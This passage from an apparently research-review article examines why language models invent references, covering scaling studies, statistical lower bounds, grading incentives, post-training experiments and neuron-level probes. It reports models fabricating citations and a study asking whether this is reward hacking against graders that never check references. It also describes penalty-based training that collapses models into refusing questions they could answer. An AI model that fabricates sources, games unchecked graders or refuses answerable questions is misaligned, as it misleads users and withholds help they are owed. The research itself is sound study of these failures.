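*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested the memory account on a much larger scale. The team asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and collected 8,913. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program called SourceVerify scored each reference by comparing it, field by field, with several databases. Another model scored the work's relevance to the topic, and the team multiplied the two scores to get a quality between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked it against human judgement. In their sample it passed no invented references, though it failed to confirm some real ones that contained errors.

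For 16 models of known size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), they fitted the equation

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The equation gives these values for three sizes of model:

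| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Model size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone explains 42%. Making a model ten times larger improves quality as much as switching to a topic with about 1,600 times as many works. Other differences, presumably including training data and methods, account for the rest of the variation, since models of equal size differed in quality by up to 0.23. Quality rose with the number of works on the topic in 37 of the 38 models, while Grok 3 showed practically no relation.

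The number of works on a topic is a cruder measure of how often a model has seen a reference than the paper's own citation count. A topic with 32 works also offers little to choose from when the prompt asks for ten references, so quality would drop somewhat even if the model remembered everything it had read. A second result avoids this problem by using citation counts. Among the references that models got right or nearly right, the median citation count fell as the models grew, from 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 806 for the 405-billion version. Larger models apparently recall less-cited papers as well as the famous ones. This is the best evidence so far that repetition governs the recall of references, but it is still a correlation. Proving causation would require training models on corpora that differ only in how often particular references appear.

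The smallest models recalled almost nothing and filled in a template. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to crowding. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one brings in noise from the others. In their simplified model, the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of directions, so quadrupling the directions halves the noise. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a bigger network lowers the noise it must exceed. The data fit this explanation, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms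 could produce the same curve.

They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, roughly 30 times as many as the largest model they tested. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but they suggest that making models larger is a very expensive way to fix references to obscure works.

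One exception is *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), which collected models' answers to questions about papers on language processing and found that the papers behind the false answers had about as many citations as those behind the sound ones. This may be because the questions were about the papers' contents, not their references. Someone who cites a paper repeats its title and authors but may repeat little of what it found, so a model could learn the reference from citations without learning the contents.

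### A lower bound from facts that appear once

In the memory account, a model makes errors because it has not retained its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, ask how much a model would have to invent even with a perfect memory. They imagine an ideal corpus in which every statement is true, each document contains at most one fact, and every fact is an arbitrary detail, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday.

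The argument starts from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, and 200 of them each state a fact found in no other document. If we remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact disappears from the corpus. A new document from the same source is much like the one we removed, so about 20% of new documents should state a fact that the corpus lacks. The share of documents that state these one-time facts, called *singletons*, therefore estimates how much the corpus is missing.

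A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear, on average, with that probability in the text it learned from. If 20% of new text states facts missing from that corpus, roughly 20% of a calibrated model's output must be statements missing from the corpus. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

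With at least 99% probability, and provided that no unseen statement is likelier to be true than another,

hallucination rate ≥ singletons/n − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents. The last two terms are tiny for a large corpus and a kind of fact that can be wrong in very many ways. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate does not exceed the singleton share, so no much higher bound can hold in general.

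Kalai and Vempala concluded that this theorem does not explain why models invent references, although people often cite it as the reason. They argue that publications are meant to be noticed, and that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, and they see no statistical reason why pre-training must lead a model to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as another cause, because a model has to fit many other kinds of information into the same parameters. Results from Smith and colleagues support that suggestion. SourceVerify could not confirm 42% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 13% of those from the 405-billion-parameter one. Singletons are a property of the corpus, so models trained on similar data should face a similar bound, which cannot explain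 a difference that large.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and Vempala, with Nachum and Zhang, later derived a more general result in OpenAI's technical paper. It follows from the fact that a program that generates only true statements could also be used to recognise them. If true statements are hard to recognise, a program that generates statements must make errors at least as often as one that tries to recognise true ones.

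Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked evenly from E. To take the quiz, a language model marks a statement as valid if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|. The model's error rate as a writer then satisfies

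error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration: the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

The proof adds up two kinds of quiz mistake, accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. The model accepts an error only if the error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of E that it accepts cannot exceed the share of its output made up of those errors. The share of training text that the model rejects equals, to within δ, the share of its output that falls below the threshold. That output consists of errors and at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so the valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality, with the factor of 2 coming from the quiz's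 even split between valid items and errors.

If true and false statements of some kind look exactly alike, a quiz-taker can only guess and will be wrong about half the time. The model will then be wrong nearly every time it makes such a statement.

The bound depends on calibration, which pre-training tends to produce. If the model put too much or too little probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training should already have corrected them. Post-training can undo this calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pre-training, but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies most directly to models that have had only pre-training.

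For arbitrary facts, the paper turns the inequality into an exact bound on singletons. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, and the model may also reply that it does not know. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The bound is nearly tight, since a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about sr.

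### If 20% of works appear once

The OpenAI paper uses birthdays as an example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of them wrong. The formula divides by the number of training examples. For references, these are mentions of works rather than distinct works, so a popular work is counted many times.

Suppose a corpus mentions 100 million different works, and 20 million of them appear exactly once. The bound then depends on how often the other 80 million appear. The table assumes perfect calibration and so many possible wrong answers that the term 2/m is negligible.

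| Average mentions of each other work | Total mentions (N) | Singleton rate (sr) | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 million | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 820 million | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 4.02 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Even in the first row, the bound is only half of 20%. A bound of about 20% would require singletons to make up 20% of all mentions. That is impossible if they are 20% of the works, because every other work is mentioned at least twice.

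A model with perfect memory would reproduce all 20 million singletons correctly, so the theorem also doesn't imply that the model will get them wrong. Singletons matter because their number shows how many other works the corpus missed entirely, and a model with perfect memory would have to make those up.

If works appear ten times on average in the training data, the bound accounts for only a small part of even the lowest rate, 14.7%, that Xu and colleagues measured without search. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes that people ask about works as often as they appear in the training data. People researching specialised topics ask about rare works much more often than that, and the error rate on those works could be far higher than the average.

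The bound may be more relevant to corrupted references, because Kalai and Vempala show that it applies separately to each type of fact. A corpus might repeat a paper's title twenty times but include its page numbers only once, so the bound could be low for titles and high for page numbers. That would fit the order in which Niimi found the fields improving, but nobody has counted how often each field appears.

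### Ways around the bound

A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. It makes no errors if it always replies "I don't know", or if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines everything else. The second example comes from the OpenAI paper, where it shows that hallucination is not inevitable. Looking references up works in a similar way, and Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database of facts even if it contains nothing beyond the training data. The database would still have a reference that a model with limited capacity may have failed to retain from its corpus.

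Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration does not keep a model from making false statements unless it also limits itself to statements in its training data. They call any output that is absent from the training data innovation, and prove that the expected false share of innovation is at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of statements absent from the training data. If there are 200 million real works and a trillion plausible references the model has never seen, at least 99.98% of the new references it writes will be false on average.

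A model that cites only well-known works is less likely to invent references, but it leaves out other valid ones. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), study the trade-off between hallucination and mode collapse, in which a model produces only part of the range of valid answers. For references, mode collapse would mean repeatedly recommending the same famous papers. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves a different limit, that combining the contributions of a model's components can produce more confidence than they justify. The resulting answer may still be true, so this proof doesn't set a minimum rate of invented references.

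Another objection is that references are less arbitrary than birthdays. The proofs assume that the training data gives no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another, but a paper called "Part I" makes a "Part II" more likely, and a journal's volume number follows from the year. Kalai and Vempala allow for mild regularities like these, though the resulting bound is weaker. Such patterns help a model get volumes and years right, but they rarely show whether a particular article exists.

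The proofs also assume that the training data contains no falsehoods. Real training data includes misprints and references to works that never existed, such as Elsevier's sample article. According to the OpenAI paper, these flaws should raise error rates further.

Experiments on the theory have used simpler material than references. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), used statements about who starred in which director's film. Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to train very simple models, which predict each word from the few before it. They counted an output as a hallucination if a judge decided it was not a review. The rate of hallucination closely followed the rate of innovation, but an output only had to pass as a review, and a reference can be plausible and still be invented. A direct test on references would need an open corpus, a count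 of how often each work appears in it, and a model trained on that corpus without post-training.

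## Whether post-training teaches models to cite what they do not know

Gaps in memory explain why a model lacks the right reference, but not why it writes a false one when it could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how models are scored. Developers compare their models on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so post-training for high scores on these tests will favour guessing.

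### What a guess is worth

Suppose a user asks for the source of a claim, and the reference the model would write has a 30% chance of being right. Right-or-wrong grading gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so giving the reference earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. A guess never scores lower than abstaining, even if it has no chance of being right.

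OpenAI's technical paper proposes that tests deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error and state the value of t in the instructions. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For the reference with a 30% chance, the scores are:

| Confidence threshold (t) | Penalty for an error | Average score for giving the reference | Score for abstaining |
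|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | +0.07 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | 0 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviews grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, such as a page number.

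Because test scores are not training rewards, the review shows what developers have reason to aim for but not how any of them trained a model. The incentive to guess could be stronger for references than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the grader checks the answer. A rater who never looks references up gives a false one the same credit as a true one, so the reference with a 30% chance of being correct gets full marks every time.

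If models invent references only because they don't know the real ones, they should invent more when a work is harder to recall, and post-training should make little difference unless it changes what they remember. If post-training rewards also encourage invention, post-trained models should invent more than their base versions, which have had only pre-training.

### Before and after post-training

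Naboulsi tested these predictions by studying whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. He registered his hypotheses and methods in May 2026, before querying any model, and reported full results in November 2026.

The study's 900 questions are divided equally between US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. In each field, a third concern well-known works, a third concern real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third ask about something that does not exist, so they have no correct reference. Naboulsi put the questions to twelve open-weight models, three base models and three post-trained versions of each. The first post-trained version had learned to imitate example answers, the second had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and the third was the finished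 release. Each model answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers in all. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its references was false, and an answer without references counted as clean.

The results give some support to both explanations. Models given only the question invented a reference in 16% of answers about well-known works, 29% of those about obscure works and 55% of those to the unanswerable questions, as the ignorance explanation predicts. Post-training also raised the estimated rate for obscure works from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the finished ones.

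Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of an invented reference by 2.4 for well-known works, and the multiplier for obscure works was statistically indistinguishable from that. Naboulsi had predicted a steeper rise for obscure works, where he thought invention would be most tempting. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised that to 83%, and the estimated multiplier was then slightly smaller for obscure works. These results count against the version of the reward account that predicts a steeper rise for obscure works. They are still compatible with the general idea, because a rater who never checks references would reward inventions about famous and obscure works equally.

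The rise looks different when we account for how often each model cites anything. The last column below shows the share of answers with an invented reference divided by the share with any reference.

| Model | Version | Answers with references | Answers with an invented reference | Invented, among answers with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| | Trained on examples | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
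| | Finished | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| | Trained on examples | 61.5% | 35.6% | 58% |
| | Finished | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tülu 3) | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| | Trained on examples | 66.6% | 28.5% | 43% |
| | Finished | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

The last column barely changes in two of the three families. It rises in the 8-billion-parameter family, partly because the finished model put more references in each answer that had any, which gave it more chances to include a false one. The finished models therefore invent more mostly because they cite far more often, and much less because their references are less reliable. The comparison is rough because a base model and its finished version did not give references for the same questions.

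Naboulsi attributes the low rates for base models partly to the models' failure to follow the prompt, so the rates are not a sign of caution either.

Reward does not easily explain most of the rise, which had already happened after training on example answers, a stage that has no reward and only teaches the model to imitate. The stage that used pairs of better and worse answers added a smaller increase, and the last stage added almost nothing. Imitation could still be a cause. If the examples contain references that the model did not retain in pre-training, it may learn to supply a reference whether or not it remembers one. OpenAI's paper mentions a related 2024 result by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model on new facts at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

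### Asking for references

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When post-trained models were given the question alone, 34.2% of their answers contained an invented reference. When the prompt also asked for at least two academic citations, 73.7% did. The same request lowered the base models' rate from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. Longer answers have more room for references, so another prompt asked for at least three full paragraphs without mentioning sources. The rate was 28 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for length, so length alone cannot explain the effect.

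Qwen2.5-72B, a base model added later, behaved like a post-trained model, with its rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi does not know why. The rate therefore does not fall for every base model, but the rise among post-trained models persisted in the larger set.

The exact rates are uncertain because a language model with web search classified most of the references. In a sample of 150 that Naboulsi labelled by hand, it caught 78% of the invented references, but 22% of those it classified as invented were real. Its classifications also became stricter partway through the study. A separate program had passed some references without review, and when Naboulsi found that many of these were false, he had the model re-examine those that could change a result. Without that correction, the rate when citations are requested is 57.2% instead of 73.7%. The gap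 between base and post-trained models is large with or without the correction.

The results are consistent with reward hacking, but also with ordinary instruction following. A post-trained model asked for two references will supply two, even if it can reproduce only one real one. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because he compared finished stages of training and did not vary the reward.

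He tested whether a careless grader would favour the post-trained answers. He trained a simple scoring program on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. It had no information on whether the works existed. On 3,600 pairs of answers from a model family it had not been trained on, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's 85.8% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, that fell to 51.6%, close to chance. The program had favoured answers with more citations, and plausible-looking details had almost no effect.

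This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because half of the program's training answers came from post-trained models, and the program appears to have learned its preference from the difference between those answers and the rest. If so, the test shows that post-trained answers are easy to recognise by their number of citations, but not whether developers' reward models would favour them. Naboulsi's remaining experiment looked for signs of invented citations in one model's internal activity. A detector trained on citations worked well, but one trained on general true and false statements failed on citations.

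In Naser's control, models told not to cite gave no references. Both the ignorance and the reward accounts predict that result, so it cannot be used to choose between them. When nothing forbids it, models do cite without an explicit request. In Naboulsi's study, 67.7% of answers contained references when the question did not ask for them, although the questions were about particular papers and cases, which invite references.

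### When a model has to cite

Chen and colleagues required models to fill a template with a set number of references in every answer, so the models could not avoid citing. When asked for five references, the base version of Qwen3-30B got 5.0% entirely right and the instruction-tuned version got 6.8%. When asked for fifteen, they got 2.3% and 3.1%. At that length, the tuned version's titles were slightly more accurate than the base version's, but its author lists were slightly less accurate.

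This is compatible with Naboulsi's large effect, because Naboulsi's rates depend on whether a model cites at all, and Chen and colleagues removed that choice. Their result matches the last column of the table above, where post-training changes reliability much less than it changes how often models cite. However, it comes from a single pair of models, and the Qwen2.5-72B result suggests that a model released as "base" may not behave like one.

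Training for reasoning may do more damage to recall. Chen and colleagues also tested models distilled to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. When asked for fifteen references, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters got 0.4% entirely right, compared with 2.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned counterpart. The distilled model did worse on every bibliographic field, and got 10.9% of titles right compared with 29.1%.

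In the 32-billion-parameter pair, the totals were 3.0% for the distilled model and 8.0% for its counterpart, but most of that gap seems to come from DOIs, which the distilled model got right 18.8% of the time and its counterpart 53.5%. Their scores on titles were close, at 35.8% and 40.2%, and the distilled model was marginally better on authors. Since the scoring may have overstated the counterpart's DOI accuracy, the 14-billion pair is the better evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest that distillation favours the structure of reasoning at the expense of memorised facts. That would be a loss of knowledge, which can happen without any reward for guessing.

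### Training models to abstain

Experiments that change the reward during training can test the incentive account more directly. Those published in 2026 mostly use short factual questions or mathematics, so they show how rewards affect guessing in general rather than how they affect invented references.

*KARL* (2026) reports that training models with right-or-wrong rewards on factual questions raised their accuracy. The training also made them stop abstaining altogether and give many false answers, as the scoring argument predicts.

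The obvious remedy is to reward abstention. TruthRL (Wei et al., 2025) gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards favor answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be correct, however hard the questions are. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

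How often a model abstains is hard to control, however. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes five versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. When the reward was −1, the same as for an error, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share of questions answered dropped sharply, and raising the reward to −0.75, −0.5 or 0 made little further difference.

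In theory, a model that earns −0.9 for abstaining should still answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 5%, and a model that earns 0 for abstaining should answer only when that chance exceeds 50%. The models may have failed to learn these thresholds, or they may have had almost no chance of being right on some questions and been almost sure to be right on the rest. In the second case, every threshold from 5% to 50% would exclude much the same questions.

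A fixed penalty also gives the model a single confidence threshold, but someone collecting leads for a literature search can tolerate more false references than someone preparing a court filing. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

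*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) found less benefit from a similar idea. Making the reward depend on the requested threshold raised the average score on a trivia test by 0.036, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the score rose in some training runs and fell in others. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points.

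*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how training with penalties can also teach a model to refuse every question, including those it could answer correctly. If the model answers a question with probability a, training changes a by adjusting an internal number, and the effect of each adjustment is proportional to a × (1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the same adjustment has much less effect once the model rarely answers.

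If the model is wrong so often that answering loses points on average, training lowers the probability of answering. The model uses much of the same internal machinery for different questions, so the probability falls for easy ones too. Once the model rarely answers, it rarely earns the points that would raise the probability again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but as answers become rarer, the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor as the reward's. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, refusals spread within ten training steps to questions that the model could still solve.

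A common way of computing the training signal can weaken the penalty for wrong answers. It scores each answer relative to the others given to the same question, and if only one is an attempt and the rest are refusals, the size of the penalty cancels out. A penalty of 4.5, which should teach the model to answer only when it is at least 82% confident, then acts like a penalty of 1 and lowers that threshold to 50%.

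References written from memory could easily meet the condition for collapse. With a penalty of 1, answering loses points on average whenever fewer than half of the references are right. Accuracy is often that low for obscure subjects, and almost always that low if every field must be correct.

Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer during training and state its confidence, c. The stated confidence scores 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and correct answers earn a separate reward. For the reference with a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.43 and stating 0 earns 0.70, so stating the true probability scores best. The software withholds low-confidence answers only after training, and users can choose different thresholds without retraining. In their experiments, this method gave more answers,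 higher accuracy and better-calibrated confidence than training with penalties.

Permission to abstain can also reduce invented references without any training. One of Naboulsi's prompts told models to say so if they were not certain that a source existed. Compared with the bare question, this prompt cut the share of answers with an invented reference from about 34% to 11%, but it also cut the share with any references from 67.7% to 31.9%. By subtraction, answers that had references and no detected inventions fell from about 34% to 21%, so the instruction removed many useful answers along with the false ones.

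A reward designed for references would have to check that the works exist and avoid giving credit for the number cited. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses the second problem in training models that search for documents before answering. A separate model scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and deducts points for irrelevant ones. Without the deduction, the model being trained could raise its score by citing everything it retrieved.

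## What happens inside a model when it writes a false reference

A model's internal activity may differ between inventing a reference and remembering one, even when the two references look the same. Researchers look for such differences with two tools. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict something about the text, such as whether an author list is wrong. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activity while the model runs and check whether the output changes too. An accurate probe shows that the activity contains information about errors, but only an intervention can show that the activity helps cause them.

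Most of the work on references concerns Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. It passes each token through 64 layers, and after each layer it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network of 27,648 neurons adjusts the result. Each neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the hidden state, in proportion to how active it is.

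### Probes for each field

Chen and colleagues chose this model because it was the most accurate of the nine they had tested. They took references that the model had written and they had already checked, put tags around the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and fed the tagged text back into the model. They recorded the hidden state of every token in each field, then trained a logistic regression for each field and layer. The regression multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the field is wrong. Half of the examples were wrong, and no topic appeared in both the training and test data.

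Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random wrong example above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained for, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on any other field, so a probe that recognises false author lists is almost useless for false titles.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. A simpler explanation could account for part of this result: surnames and the digits of a year produce very different hidden states whether or not they are correct, so a probe trained on one may work poorly on the other. The separation was also weaker in Mistral Small 24B, where probes transferred noticeably better between fields. But Naboulsi's detector, built for true and false statements in general, also failed on citations, which suggests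 that there is no single "false" signal.

The probes may be detecting patterns in the text as well as traces of memory. The year probe did best at layer 2, with an AUC of 0.83, and got worse in deeper layers. That early in the network, a hidden state still mostly reflects the token itself. References with recent dates are more often false, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognizing recent years. This explanation fits the author probe less well, because its AUC rose from 0.89 at layer 8 to 0.94 at layer 46 although the text was the same.

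### From hidden states to single neurons

To find individual neurons that go with errors, Chen and colleagues used a measure called CETT:

CETT = (size of the neuron's activation × length of its pattern) / length of the layer's total output.

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a pattern of length 3, and its layer's total output has length 60, its score is 2 × 3 / 60 = 0.1. Averaging each neuron's score over the tokens of a field gives 1,769,472 scores per reference, one for each neuron in the model.

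For each field, they fitted another logistic regression to these scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that had a nonzero weight in more than 60% of the runs and were more active when the field was wrong. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neurons met these criteria, so the selection is unlikely to be due to chance.

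### Silencing and amplifying the neurons

Chen and colleagues multiplied the activation of the selected neurons by a fixed number while the model wrote new references. Multiplying by 0 silences a neuron, and multiplying by 4 amplifies it. As a control, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen neurons in five trials. The table shows the accuracy of each field when they changed that field's neurons.

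| Field | No change | Own neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Own neurons amplified fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Silencing helped titles and authors, hurt years and venues, and made almost no difference to DOIs. The average gain across the five fields was about one percentage point.

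Even the two clear gains are uncertain. Each condition used 20 prompts, covering ten topics in two citation styles, and each prompt asked for five references, or about 100 in total. The author percentages match 17 and 23 correct author lists out of 97, a difference of six references. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 points even if the references were independent, and references from the same prompt are not. The model also chose which papers to list, so it may have scored higher by naming more famous papers, without remembering any of them better.

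Chen and colleagues rely more on the comparison with random neurons, where the selected neurons did better in four of the five fields. Much of that advantage comes from the control's poor results. Silencing random neurons cut title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large loss from so few neurons out of nearly 1.8 million. Some of them may have been important by chance. But it's also possible that any small disturbance makes the model list different papers, so accuracy swings widely, in which case gains of six points mean little. The significance test gave p = 0.062, the lowest value possible with only four usable pairs.

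Amplification had much larger effects, and accuracy on the target field fell in all five cases. This is better evidence that the neurons matter, but it does not show that they specifically produce errors. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold also reduced author accuracy to zero and left the other three fields at 11% or less. A change that strong may simply push the network outside the range in which it works. At twofold amplification, title accuracy was still 73.2%. The random control covered only silencing, so the effect of amplifying 224 arbitrary neurons is unknown.

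The DOI neurons gave the most selective result. Amplifying them fourfold lowered DOI accuracy and raised accuracy in every other field. Author accuracy rose to 23.7%, the same as when Chen and colleagues silenced the author neurons, so the case for "author hallucination neurons" is weak.

### Hallucination neurons in general questions

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, had earlier used CETT on trivia questions. They asked a model each question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. In each of six models, a classifier using fewer than one in a thousand neurons separated right from wrong answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons were 56% to 68% accurate.

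The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, and instruction tuning had changed these neurons less than most others. Gao and colleagues therefore trace the neurons to pre-training. That fits Naboulsi's evidence that post-training has little effect on the reliability of references.

When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, drop correct answers after a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues suggest that the neurons promote compliance at the expense of truth. A prompt that requires ten references seems likely to invite such compliance, but the study did not test generated references. Its intervention experiments also measured compliance, not factual errors, and Gao and colleagues say that silencing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control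 hallucination.

Two replications in 2026 did measure accuracy, and neither found that silencing the neurons improved it. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, silenced such neurons in three models, and the error rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, silenced nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. They count the drop as support for a causal role because it is statistically significant, but if these neurons caused false answers, silencing them should have made the model more accurate.

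Detection was more reliable, at least within one kind of task. Vaddi and Vaddi measured an average AUC of 0.78 when they trained and tested a classifier in the same domain, and 0.56 when they tested it in another. Their domains included labelling the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, so the tasks differed as much as the subject matter. Cavus and colleagues found that classifiers transferred between three sets of factual questions with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

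Cavus and colleagues also explain why silencing might have so little effect. Of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma, 19 closely tracked the activity of neurons the method had passed over. When several neurons carry the same information, a regression designed to use few weights keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily, and silencing that one leaves the others active. Chen and colleagues resampled their data to guard against unstable choices, but that does not rule out close substitutes for the neurons they kept.

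### When a familiar name switches off refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what makes a model answer at all. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and examined the models' hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state using a few of many thousands of components. Some components were active almost only for names that the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for names that it could not. One of the second kind was active for "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

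Strengthening the "unknown" component made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question, even about famous players. Strengthening the "known" component could make it invent facts about a player who does not exist. Ferrando and colleagues found these components in the base model, and the same components controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently repurposed an existing familiarity signal.

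The "unknown" component also made later layers attend less to the name. Those layers normally retrieve facts about it, so the same component can both make refusal more likely and interfere with recall.

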